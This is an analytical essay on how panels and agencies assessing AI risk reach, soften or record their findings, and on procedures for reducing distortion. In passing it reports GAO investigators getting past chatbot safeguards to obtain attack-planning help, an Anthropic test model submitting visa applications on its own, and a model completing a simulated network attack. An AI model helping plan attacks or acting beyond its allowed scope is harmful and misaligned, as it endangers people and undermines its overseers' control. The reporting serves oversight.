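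The published wording is weaker than what two members evidently believe, but that doesn't prove that consensus drafting diluted the panel's view. Those two are probably among the more worried of the 40, so any fair average of the panel's views would be milder than theirs even if nobody compromised. Without the other 38 estimates, a reader can't tell whether the text is too mild, too alarming or about right as a summary of the group.

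The complaint has more force against the Safety Report. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects in 2026 to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. They announced the change and explained that the UN panel would cover the wider subjects. But the 2024 rules let the chair choose the scope, and a chair who studied discrimination by existing software might have kept what Bengio removed.

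Tucker and colleagues have their own interests. They work on AI policy, and the article discloses that Virginia Dignum, one of the five, served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. Researchers who study catastrophic risk might well have counted the same pages and complained that only one finding in eight covered their subject.

### Findings that events overtook

A finding about AI can look too cautious within a year even if nobody softened it to reach agreement. In March 2025 the US National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a study by a committee that had to agree on its conclusions. Broadly, the committee found that AI tools could help design fairly simple biological components, such as toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch. Later that year, researchers in California reported that they had used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses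 that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked in the laboratory.

The newer viruses can't infect people, and the researchers used a well-known virus as their starting point. The committee's conclusion may therefore still hold for the viruses that biosecurity officials fear most. But anyone who quoted it in 2026 as an unqualified statement that AI can't design viruses would have misled their audience.

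A critic who calls the conclusion diluted would have to show that committee members accepted weaker wording even though they already thought such designs possible or expected them within months. The experiment can't show that, because it was done after they wrote. It does show the problem with writing that AI "cannot" do something without adding how long that is likely to remain true.

Even a careful forecast can soon be out of date. Bengio and colleagues reported that experts saw a 50 per cent chance of AI systems solving 75 per cent of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2030. The UN panel reported that the best score had reached 88 per cent in 2026 on a set that included harder problems. The experts had expected slower progress. A better drafting procedure would not have helped, because they gave their numbers in a survey and had no shared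 text to negotiate.

It is fairest to judge a report by what its writers could have known when they stopped collecting evidence. By that standard, most of the Safety Report's gaps on cyberattacks are excusable, but one of its figures on the pace of AI progress is harder to explain. Bengio and colleagues project AI capabilities to 2030 by assuming that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, an average over about six years. The UN panel reproduced a faster doubling time of 4.6 months, for a period starting in October 2024, more than a year before the Safety Report's cut-off. At the faster rate, half-hour tasks would grow in four years to about 690 hours, or four months of full-time work, compared with seven working days at the slower rate.

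The writers may have had good reasons for using the slower rate. A trend over one year is less reliable than one over six, and the estimate of 4.6 months also uses results from 2026 that they couldn't have seen. The two series may also use different success rates. Drafts and reviewers' comments like those the climate panel releases would show whether anyone proposed the faster figure and how the writers replied.

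## Who sits on the American, British and European bodies

Most of the experts who wrote the Safety Report and the UN panel's report don't answer to a government department. In October 2026 the United States gave a similar job to senior officials on President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is named after his preferred term for AI. The force has to assess AI's risks while also keeping America ahead in the technology, and it has asked a council made up largely of executives and investors for a report on those risks. Britain and the United States also have institutes that run their own tests of AI systems, the European Union has a panel that excludes AI companies' employees, and the US Congress's auditors have published their own assessment.

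### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. His vice-chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, in the Hindustan Times, cites a Wall Street Journal list of other members that includes the vice-president, the defence and treasury secretaries, and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. Two outsiders also take part: David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former chief adviser on AI, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

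People this senior can make their departments act on a finding. But they have little time to study test results, so the staff who prepare their papers will probably have a lot of influence. The force reports to the president and to Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), so she will receive an assessment that she helped to agree on.

Trump wrote that the force would coordinate federal work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Its charter also requires it to review the risks of AI and how companies report hacks and other incidents. Clayton sees these tasks as compatible. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind would increase the danger from America's adversaries.

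A threat estimate can reasonably include the danger of a rival country taking the lead. Suppose that delaying a new model by three months would cut the chance of a serious accident from 4 to 2 per cent but raise the chance of a rival taking the lead from 10 to 15 per cent. A body that looked only at accidents would recommend the delay without considering the second effect. But if the force published only the conclusion that speed is safer, readers couldn't tell whether it thought the risk of an accident was small or worth taking. An official who was more worried about accidents would also have to argue against the force's main purpose.

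The force has partly decided in advance who should manage the risks, since officials told the Journal that it would leave them mainly to the industry. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the voluntary safety accord that AI chief executives signed in September (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A finding that voluntary controls don't work would therefore embarrass some of the people assessing them. The force couldn't impose stricter controls itself, because it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

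The 120 days began on 15 October 2026, when the force adopted its charter, and end on 12 February 2027, although its work could continue or move to an agency. At their first meeting, members agreed to commission the risk report and to develop a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches and "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). They also planned to consult consumer groups and civil liberties advocates. According to the White House account in NDTV, they did not discuss new laws or rules. The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of such incidents.

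On 3 December members of the force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which had signed the accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and each will aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they keep to these dates, the force may have only 12 days to learn from the reviews before its deadline.

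### A joint estimate on encryption

The day before that meeting, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, published a joint threat estimate with Cairncross's office and the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity. AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affected the security of some current cryptography. The three agencies wrote that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography", and that they had consulted the companies in reaching this view.

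This sentence rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. A hostile government may already be able to read the messages of a few important targets, or a method may emerge in five years that could break most encryption, and the sentence would still be true. An agency worried about either possibility could sign it, as could an agency that saw no threat.

The NSA also issued its own advice, which called the discoveries, alongside the known danger from quantum computers, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presents this advice as conflicting with the joint statement, but quotes Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who thought the two texts addressed different questions. Spies can collect encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, so a secret that has to last for decades may be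 at risk even if nobody can read it yet.

Povolny's explanation is plausible, and the two texts don't show that the NSA gave up stronger wording to get a joint statement. All three agencies also urged companies to upgrade their encryption quickly. Still, an official who read only the joint assessment could easily have missed the danger to long-lived secrets. In an intelligence estimate, the NSA could have added its view as a footnote to the shared text instead of publishing it separately.

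At the December meeting, the force and the companies repeated the joint assessment. Their agreement adds little evidence, because the agencies had consulted AI companies for the assessment and Cairncross's office had helped write it.

### The President's science council

The force commissioned its risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The council had apparently not published it by early December 2026.

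Trump named 13 members of the council in March 2026. Twelve were executives or investors, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and one was an academic, the physicist John Martinis. Sacks takes part in the force that commissioned the report and co-chairs the council that will write it. President Biden's council, appointed in 2021, had 30 members, most of them from universities but some from Microsoft, Nvidia and Google.

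The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the membership of such bodies to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The Act sets no quotas, and judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce the requirement. The administration could argue that the council is balanced because some members' companies compete with one another. A critic could reply that rival technology companies may still share an interest in light regulation, and that hospitals and power companies would suffer most from the attacks the council has to assess.

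The main criticism is that members have a financial interest in what the reports conclude. Meta and Nvidia signed the safety accord, so a report on model control and accountability could affect how the government treats them. Nvidia also sells chips to companies that train AI models, and would lose sales if a warning led governments to restrict training.

But commercial interests don't always favour a reassuring report. A company that sells security software benefits from alarm about cyberattacks, and a rule that applied only to the most capable models might hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself. Some sceptics cited in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) argue that talk of an AI catastrophe could lead to rules that favour large companies over small ones. If they are right, an executive of a large company might gain from an overestimate of the risk.

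The best argument for appointing executives is that they can get information outsiders can't, such as how often an unreleased model has failed to follow its instructions or what a proposed safeguard would cost. But a chief executive usually gets such information from employees, whom the council could question directly. Industry experience also helps less with some subjects, since running a chip company doesn't teach anyone whether a novice could grow a dangerous virus.

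The academic cannot change the council's position much without persuading the others. Suppose that 12 members put a risk at 5 per cent and the academic puts it at 40. The median would be 5 per cent and the mean 7.7, and the academic would lose any vote by 12 to one. The same would be true of a lone executive among 12 academics. Recording dissent would at least let readers see that somebody disagreed, and why.

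The list of members shows that they have a stake in AI, but not that this stake has distorted a finding. Once the council publishes its report, a second panel without ties to the industry could assess the same evidence. Comparing the two panels' conclusions, much as researchers compare the votes of drug advisory committee members with and without industry ties, could reveal a difference but would not show which panel was right.

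### Institutes that run their own tests

A testing institute can give the council, or anyone else, evidence that doesn't depend on what executives say. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff work for the government and ministers are ultimately responsible for what it publishes. It has recruited from universities and AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who became its research director in 2024, had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Recruits from AI companies know how to test a model, but they may have friends at the companies whose models they test, or hope to go back to them.

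The American equivalent is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director.

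The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could then be altered or muted in deference to the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. For now, the lack of published reports may matter more than who edits them, because outsiders can't check unpublished findings.

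Some testing may also be moving from the centre to American intelligence agencies. Developers let these agencies examine their most advanced models before release, under what TVW describes as a voluntary partnership. The agencies know a lot about how foreign governments might use a model, but they tend to keep their findings secret.

Access to unreleased models is voluntary in Britain too. A company that expects a bad result can offer less testing time or a more restricted version of the model. The institute might then miss a dangerous ability and underestimate the risk in its published assessment, even if nobody had asked it to change the text. But companies sometimes want strong testers. OpenAI asked American policymakers to give the centre more money and support, perhaps because a good result from a respected tester helps a company sell its product.

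#### Three successes in ten attempts

In April 2026 the British institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. A ministry that disliked this result could question the test, but it couldn't reasonably ask the institute to change the number.

If a model completes a network attack in three of ten attempts, "the model can carry out a complete network attack" and "the model usually fails to complete a network attack" are both accurate. Two ministries could argue for weeks over which sentence belongs in a summary. Printing "three of ten" avoids that argument, but somebody still has to decide whether the result appears on the first page or the fortieth.

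Ten attempts also leave a lot of statistical uncertainty. If the model has the same chance of success each time, three successes give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for its true success rate. Thirty successes in a hundred attempts would narrow this to between 21 and 40 per cent. But more attempts on the same simulated network would be weak evidence of how the model would do on a different one.

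Attackers can often try again, so a 30 per cent success rate is more serious than it might sound to a minister. If the attempts are independent, five of them give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). That figure would be far too high if the first failed attempt alerted the hospital's security staff. The institute acknowledged that its simulated networks had no active defenders, so the test couldn't measure how often that would happen.

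The count is an even weaker guide to what next year's models will do. If every step were equally hard and independent, a system that got each step right 96.3 per cent of the time would complete all 32 steps about 30 per cent of the time. Raising its success rate per step to 99 per cent would raise its completion rate to about 72 per cent. But in real attacks some steps are much harder than others, so the testers would need to know where the seven failed attempts went wrong to make a good forecast.

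Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the Safety Report, told the Associated Press that checking only whether an AI agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Similarly, a count of completed attacks treats an attempt that stopped at the second step the same as one that stopped at the thirty-first.

The five members who disagreed about the hospital sentence could therefore all accept the institute's result and keep their estimates, which ranged from 25 to 85 per cent. They would still have to judge how many criminals can use such a model, how well hospitals defend themselves and whether attackers need AI at all. Testing improves their estimate of what the model can do, but most of the threat estimate remains open to negotiation.

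### The European Union's scientific panel

Unlike the British institute, the EU's panel has a legal route to companies' evidence. It relies on the Commission to demand a company's documents, but the Commission can fine the company, so the panel depends less on goodwill.

The panel's other power under the AI Act is to send the AI Office a qualified alert. The panel can do so if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that the model is capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. It has to give its reasons and describe the relevant facts. A sentence such as "AI could contribute to attacks on hospitals" would probably not be enough, because it doesn't identify a model or explain how that model creates the danger. This requirement makes it harder for the panel to settle a disagreement with vague wording.

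An alert needs 31 votes no matter how many of the 60 experts reply, so low turnout makes one much harder to send. If only 40 reply, more than three quarters of them have to support it. Part-time advisers are often busy, so an alert could fail because too few of them replied by email.

An alert lets the Commission investigate the model and, if necessary, require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. By Underdal's reasoning, members with something to lose would resist an alert much more than they would a general opinion. The ban on AI companies' employees excludes the people with the most obvious reason to resist, but not everyone with financial ties to a company.

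The Commission selected the experts and supplies some of their staff, and it may decide not to act on an alert. It had to follow published rules on expertise and independence when selecting them, and its role doesn't mean that it chose compliant experts. But it could ignore an awkward warning more easily than a company could.

### An assessment by one office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the federal government on behalf of Congress. Its head serves a single 15-year term and so has less reason than most officials to worry about reappointment. GAO's staff can consult many people and write the report themselves, without asking agencies to agree on the text.

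For *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), GAO reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a multi-day meeting of outside experts. The report found that AI has increased the reach and impact of cyberattacks. In February 2026, for example, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices with stolen passwords. Unlike most American intelligence estimates, the report also covers defence, including the use of AI to scan software for flaws.

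The report's summary doesn't say whether attackers or defenders are gaining more, perhaps because the evidence is poor. GAO notes that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence, which is also a reason to be careful with the British institute's count. GAO took its examples of recent attacks from industry reporting, so it relies on companies for some of its evidence even though none of them has a seat.

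GAO usually sends a draft to the agencies concerned, prints their formal comments and replies to them. An agency can point out a mistake, but it can't remove a finding by refusing to sign. GAO also replied to AI companies in a different report. In the spring of 2026, its investigators secretly tested whether they could get round the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. All four supplied information that could help someone plan an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Testing an unreleased model would have required the companies' cooperation, but these products were already on the market.

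Anthropic objected that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results didn't support comparisons among the four systems. GAO agreed. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused many requests, and asked where some of the details in the investigators' plans had come from. GAO referred to its account of the methods and maintained that ChatGPT had eventually provided information an attacker could use. When departments clear a draft in private, readers usually can't tell whether an objection corrected a mistake or just removed an unwelcome sentence.

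## Procedures that could reduce distortion

GAO prints agencies' objections to its reports beside its own replies, and other assessment bodies could easily do the same. This helps readers judge changes requested after a draft is written. Publishing objections wouldn't have corrected the American missile estimates, because all the agencies made the same mistake, or the 2007 sea-level range, because the authors had left out the ice. A body therefore needs several procedures, and members with a stake in the outcome will look for ways around each one.

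### Private estimates before discussion

A body can limit bargaining by asking members for their numerical estimates before anyone speaks. In the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, experts answer privately, see the group's answers without names attached, and then answer again. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction.

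In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts give private estimates, hold a discussion, and then give private estimates again. A facilitator steers the discussion towards the questions on which they differ most, and a formula combines their final answers. The experts don't have to agree, or even to change their first estimates, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). A reluctant member can therefore submit a low estimate but can't veto anyone else's.

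*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on 14 questions about Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as how many starfish divers would find on one reef. The 76 participants, split into eight groups, gave a best guess and a range for each answer, which were later compared with monitoring data. Even before the groups discussed their answers, the median group's error score was about a quarter lower than the median individual's. Of the 58 people who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best guess after the discussion, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate.

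The participants also became less overconfident. Their ranges were meant to contain the right answer 80 per cent of the time. The typical group's ranges did so 69 per cent of the time in the first round and 77 per cent in the second.

In the trial, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not among those whom colleagues had recommended. A ministry that nominates its best-known specialist as a member may therefore overlook a better forecaster.

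Hemming and colleagues didn't compare these groups with groups that had to negotiate an answer, and no one's budget depended on the answers about starfish. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review of earlier experiments, comes closer to that comparison. Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. They also did better than simple averages of estimates from people who had never exchanged views in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. The review found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, so a body needn't worry much about which one it picks. However, many of the experiments used simplified versions of Delphi, and a count of studies doesn't show how large the gains were.

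Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI would help criminals who hold companies' data to ransom. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The work took a lot of time because a single scenario can require 50 estimates from each expert in each round. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about whether each step of an attack would succeed, partly because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent but a number of attackers has no such limit. The disagreement also showed which questions needed more research, which a negotiated text would probably have hidden.

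To save time, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five imaginary experts. The model's estimates of probabilities were close to the human ones, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower, and the imaginary experts disagreed less than the real ones did. A body that relied on simulated experts might mistake the consistency of one model's answers for agreement among experts. Jackson and colleagues add that using language models to judge the risk from similar systems is circular.

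Private estimates don't correct a biased choice of members. They protect an official from pressure by colleagues, but the official's own ministry can still dictate the number. Organisers also need to choose the formula for combining the estimates before they see them, or they can pick whichever one gives the result they want. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that confident people are no more accurate on average, which is a reason not to give their estimates more weight.

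A body can use the same method to choose its topics, which would partly answer the UN panel's critics. For the *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants proposed issues, scored them anonymously, discussed them and scored them again. The organisers didn't seek consensus, so that peer pressure wouldn't distort the scores.

### Publishing every member's estimate

Pooling still gives the reader a single number, but an official body can publish the separate numbers as well. Four times a year, the US Federal Reserve releases a chart of where its policymakers think interest rates should be over the next few years, with one unnamed dot for each person. An assessment body could publish its members' probabilities in the same way with almost no extra work.

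The difficult choice is whether to name the members. If members aren't named, as in the American judgements on COVID-19, readers can't give more weight to those who know most. But naming people can make them more cautious, as Swank and colleagues' study of Federal Reserve transcripts suggests. Still, members may find it easier to stand by a number they wrote down before a meeting than an objection they made aloud to the chairman.

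Publishing estimates under agencies' names could also encourage them to exaggerate risks. An agency that publishes an estimate of 40 per cent when it believes the probability is 20 per cent will look vigilant if the harm occurs, and few people will complain if it doesn't. An agency that publishes 2 per cent runs a much bigger risk of public blame. Named estimates may therefore be too high, even for a harm that a negotiated text would understate.

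One compromise is to print each member's field of expertise but not their name. This could work for a panel of 40, but if the members were three agencies, anyone who follows the subject could guess which was which.

### Dissents with reasons

Unlike a spread of numbers, recorded dissent can show why members disagree, provided the rules require each dissenter to give a number, a reason and the evidence that would change their mind. The Army's footnote on Soviet missiles was useful because its argument could be checked against photographs. Policymakers would have learned very little from a footnote saying only that one agency considered the estimate too high.

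The intelligence record provides good evidence that footnotes preserve a minority's view, but little evidence that anybody acts on it. The State Department's dissent on Iraq was left out of the public version, so a body should require every published version, including the summary and the press release, to carry the same dissents.

Publishing a dissent lets a government that would rather do nothing quote it as proof that the experts disagree. But leaving it out gives the dissenter a reason to reveal it later, which could do more damage. Requiring dissenters to explain their objections at least lets other experts answer them in the same document.

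Printing every view can also make a weak one look strong. Suppose 38 members put a risk at about 10 per cent and two put it at 0.1 per cent. If each side gets one paragraph, readers may think the panel is evenly split. Stating how many members hold each view corrects that impression, although agreement among the 38 is weaker evidence than it appears if they trained in the same departments. A body could also refuse to print dissents that cite no evidence, which would exclude some poor arguments but also some early warnings about dangers that nobody has yet been able to study.

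### Limits on governments' power to edit

The rules of the International AI Safety Report let governments comment on the scientific text but not edit it. The best evidence for this rule comes from climate assessments, where delegates meeting in Berlin used their power to approve a summary to delete awkward charts. The rule doesn't protect against authors who are themselves too cautious, and a government that can't edit the text can still nominate different experts, narrow the mandate or ignore the report.

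*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, would give governments slightly more power. A committee of experts would write the annual report, and their wording would stand unless two thirds of a 40-state council (27 states) voted for an amendment. A single state could add a footnote of dissent, much as states can attach reservations to a treaty.

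This would stop one government from weakening a sentence on its own. But the council would also have to approve the finished report by a two-thirds vote, so 14 states could threaten to reject the whole document over a sentence they couldn't amend. The experts would need consensus among themselves too, so one reluctant expert could weaken the text before any government saw it. Morse and colleagues try to limit this by asking the experts to include "all credible positions", but somebody has to decide which are credible.

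A less prominent proposal may be the best safeguard. Working groups would publish preliminary reports as soon as they approved them, so readers could compare those reports with the version that governments amended.

Morse and colleagues point out that the General Assembly and the International Atomic Energy Agency already use two-thirds votes for important matters. This shows that governments can accept the rule, but not that it produces more accurate findings. The UN chose a panel whose findings need no government approval, so nobody has tried the proposal.

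### Interests, money and staff

Rules about editing don't help if the wrong people write the text. Tucker and colleagues compare how three organisations handle their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish itemised declarations for each member and to have a committee that can make people recuse themselves from subjects in which they have an interest.

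Itemised declarations of interest let outsiders check whether members with similar interests reached similar conclusions, but a form won't capture a friendship or the hope of a future job. Recusal deprives the body of a member's knowledge, and it is hard to apply to government agencies because the findings could affect almost every agency's budget. Whoever decides on recusals can also change the result, so the body should settle them before members give their estimates.

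Tucker and colleagues also recommend that governments pay into a common fund, so that no donor's money supports a particular report. They want the UN to separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat. Both ideas are sensible, but they rest on argument rather than a comparison of bodies funded in different ways. A large donor could still threaten to leave the fund, though multi-year commitments would weaken that threat. It could also lend the panel staff instead of money. An independent secretariat would also have its own interests, because a body that exists to warn about AI may find it easier to raise money when people are worried.

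### An assigned opposing team

Most of these procedures do little about a mistake that every member shares. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommended dividing an assessment between a "blue" team, which tries to judge the risk objectively, and a "red" team, which tries to show that there is a danger. The teams then criticise each other's work over several rounds.

Their reason is that a calculation gives the probability of harm only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

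P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. For a risk that small, the chance of a mistake in the argument matters far more than the calculated figure. The correction is usually smaller for larger estimates, but it can still matter. An agency that puts a risk at 2 per cent should raise its estimate to 3.8 per cent if it sees one chance in ten that its argument is flawed and thinks the risk would then be 20 per cent.

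Ord and colleagues argued for opposing teams but didn't test them. The 1976 Team B exercise shows the risk of letting officials choose a team's members for their opinions. Choosing them by lot would help. A red team that looks only for danger will tend to push estimates up, so it would also help to have a second team argue that the danger is smaller than the draft suggests. An assessment body can still make the exercise meaningless by giving the team one afternoon and no access to the data, so it should publish the team's criticism with its reply. Ord and colleagues thought the most effective way to remove many errors was to have other people repeat the calculations independently.

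### A public log of changes

A log would record each important change between the draft and the final text, including the old and new wording, who asked for the change and what evidence they gave. A change made without evidence would probably be a concession. Researchers were able to trace what happened to the climate panel's summaries because the panel releases similar records. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its responses to expert feedback and summaries of its meetings.

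A log takes staff time, because a long report can draw tens of thousands of comments. Members can also bypass it by making demands by telephone before a draft exists, much as the Federal Reserve's chairman seems to have secured votes before meetings. Collecting members' private estimates at the start would partly solve this problem. If the members' median estimate was 17 per cent in March and the first draft in May gave 6 per cent, readers could ask why it had changed, even if the log was empty.

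### Scoring forecasts after the event

If a forecast has a date and a clear test, the body can later check it. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a member believes that the probability is p but reports q, the expected penalty is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on what the member reports, so the member gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting p. An agency that believes the probability is 40 per cent but reports 80 per cent adds 0.16 to its expected penalty. The penalty discourages agencies from exaggerating to move an average, but only if they care more about their score than about the government's decision.

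Even 20 independent forecasts of similar harms might not settle which agency is right. If none of the harms happened, a risk of 40 per cent for each could almost be ruled out, because the chance of that result would be about 1 in 27,000. But the chance would be 12 per cent if each risk were 10 per cent, and 67 per cent if each were 2 per cent, so it would still be hard to choose between those two estimates.

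Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened, so nobody can score forecasts of them directly. They suggest checking parts of a model instead, for example by measuring how much AI helps novice hackers in a controlled trial and comparing the result with the figure assumed in the model. They also recommend listing each assumption with its evidence, and updating the estimates when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable model. Without such updates, a body that reports once a year could publish an estimate it already knows is out of date.

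Members can protect their scores by forecasting only easy questions, so somebody else should choose the questions. It would also be safer to ask both specialists and people with good forecasting records, and score them on the same questions, than to replace the specialists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of studies, calls it a misconception that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 per cent. In the best study it found, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

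### What three agencies would tell a minister

The table shows what the three agencies from the earlier example might publish under each procedure. They privately put the chance of an AI-enabled harm next year at 2, 10 and 40 per cent, and could all sign a figure of 6 per cent. Their minister will act if the chance reaches 15 per cent.

| Procedure | Published result | What the minister learns |
|---|---|---|
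| Negotiated text | 6% | The risk appears to be well below the threshold |
| Private estimates, pooled | Mean 17.3%, median 10% | The decision depends on the formula |
| Full spread | 2%, 10%, 40% | One agency in three would act |
| Recorded dissent | 10%, with reasoned dissents at 2% and 40% | The agencies disagree about whether criminals can hire skilled help |
| Scientists' text, comments only | 17%, with the lowest agency's objection and a reply | The scientists would act, and one agency explains why it wouldn't |
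| Amendment by two thirds | 17% cut to 10%, with a footnote from the highest agency | Two agencies outvoted the scientists |
| Disclosure and recusal | 6%, 10% or 25%, depending on who withdraws | The result depends heavily on who takes part |
| Pooled funding, separate staff | Any of these figures | Nothing new about the risk, but the first draft is easier to trust |
| Opposing team | The lowest estimate rises from 2% to 3.8% | That agency's figure depends on an argument that may be wrong |
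| Log of changes | "17% changed to 6%, no new evidence" | The lower figure is probably a concession |
| Scoring | Each agency's past forecasts and results | Which agency has been more accurate, after enough forecasts |

With three agencies, a two-thirds vote needs only two. The agencies at 2 and 10 per cent both prefer a figure of 10 over 17, so they would vote to lower it to 10. The agency at 2 per cent couldn't push the figure lower than that, because neither of the others would support it.

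Each recusal figure is the mean of the remaining estimates. If the agency at 2 per cent has to withdraw, the mean rises to 25 per cent. If the agency at 40 per cent has to withdraw, the mean falls to 6 per cent, the same figure the veto produced. If both withdraw, the only remaining estimate is 10 per cent.

The full spread of estimates can help the minister decide whether to act. Suppose the minister gives the agency at 40 per cent a weight of w and divides the remaining weight equally between the other two, whose average is 6 per cent. The minister's estimate is then 40w + 6(1 − w), which reaches the 15 per cent threshold for acting when w is about 0.26. The minister should therefore act if that agency deserves more weight than this. Judging how much weight it deserves is still hard, but the minister can ask about the agency's sources and record.

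### Evidence that nobody can publish

Some of the agencies' evidence will come from spies or belong to AI companies. Jackson and colleagues report support among their workshop participants for tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the broad findings while trusted technical bodies see the detailed scenarios and figures. An AI body could publish its probabilities and the main reasons for its disagreements, and put the sources in a secret annex. It could then ask a reviewer with access to both to check that the public version left out no dissent.

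If an agency's estimate jumps from 10 to 40 per cent, a hostile government may guess from the number alone that the agency has a new source. But officials can also use secrecy to hide an embarrassing disagreement, so the body should have to explain to the reviewer why it withheld each item.

Companies may keep quiet about dangers because they fear lawsuits or bad publicity. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for those who report a danger in good faith, and an independent organisation to receive the reports. They cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was created because companies hesitated to share information directly with regulators. A similar system for AI would give an assessment body more evidence, but a company could still leave out its worst results.

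### A design for an AI body

For a standing body of about 40 experts, it seems most useful to let governments comment on reports but not vote on them, because approval takes time and the evidence that it makes governments act is weak. If governments insisted on a vote, they should be able to amend the text by a two-thirds majority but not to block its release.

| Part of the design | Basis |
|---|---|
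| Members give private, dated probabilities, discuss them and answer again before anyone drafts | Evidence from trials, though not with members whose budgets were at stake |
| The body publishes every estimate with the member's field, plus a mean and median | Argument, with some evidence that naming people discourages dissent |
| Dissenters give a number, a reason and a test, which appear in every version | Evidence that footnotes preserve minority views; argument that this format makes them more useful |
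| Scientists control the text and publish governments' comments with replies | Evidence that governments with approval powers delete findings; argument that this rule prevents it without other harm |
| Members come from several disciplines and declare their interests, and a committee settles recusals in advance | Argument, with arithmetic showing the value of independent errors |
| Donors pay into a common fund for several years, and the body employs its own staff | Argument |
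| Two teams chosen by lot argue that the draft is too high and too low | Argument |
| A public log explains each important change | Evidence that such records let researchers trace changes; argument that they deter concessions |
| Outsiders choose test questions and score the answers | Mathematics shows that honest forecasts score best; argument that members will care about their scores |
| An outside reviewer checks the public version against the secret annex | Argument |

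A body that can't adopt all of these procedures should start with the private estimates. Forty people can write down a few probabilities in an afternoon, and comparing those with the final text would show whether the drafters weakened the group's view. Outsiders could also score the estimates against later events. The Super Intelligence Force could do this before its February deadline without any new legal powers, although its members would have to accept that the president might see how much they disagreed.
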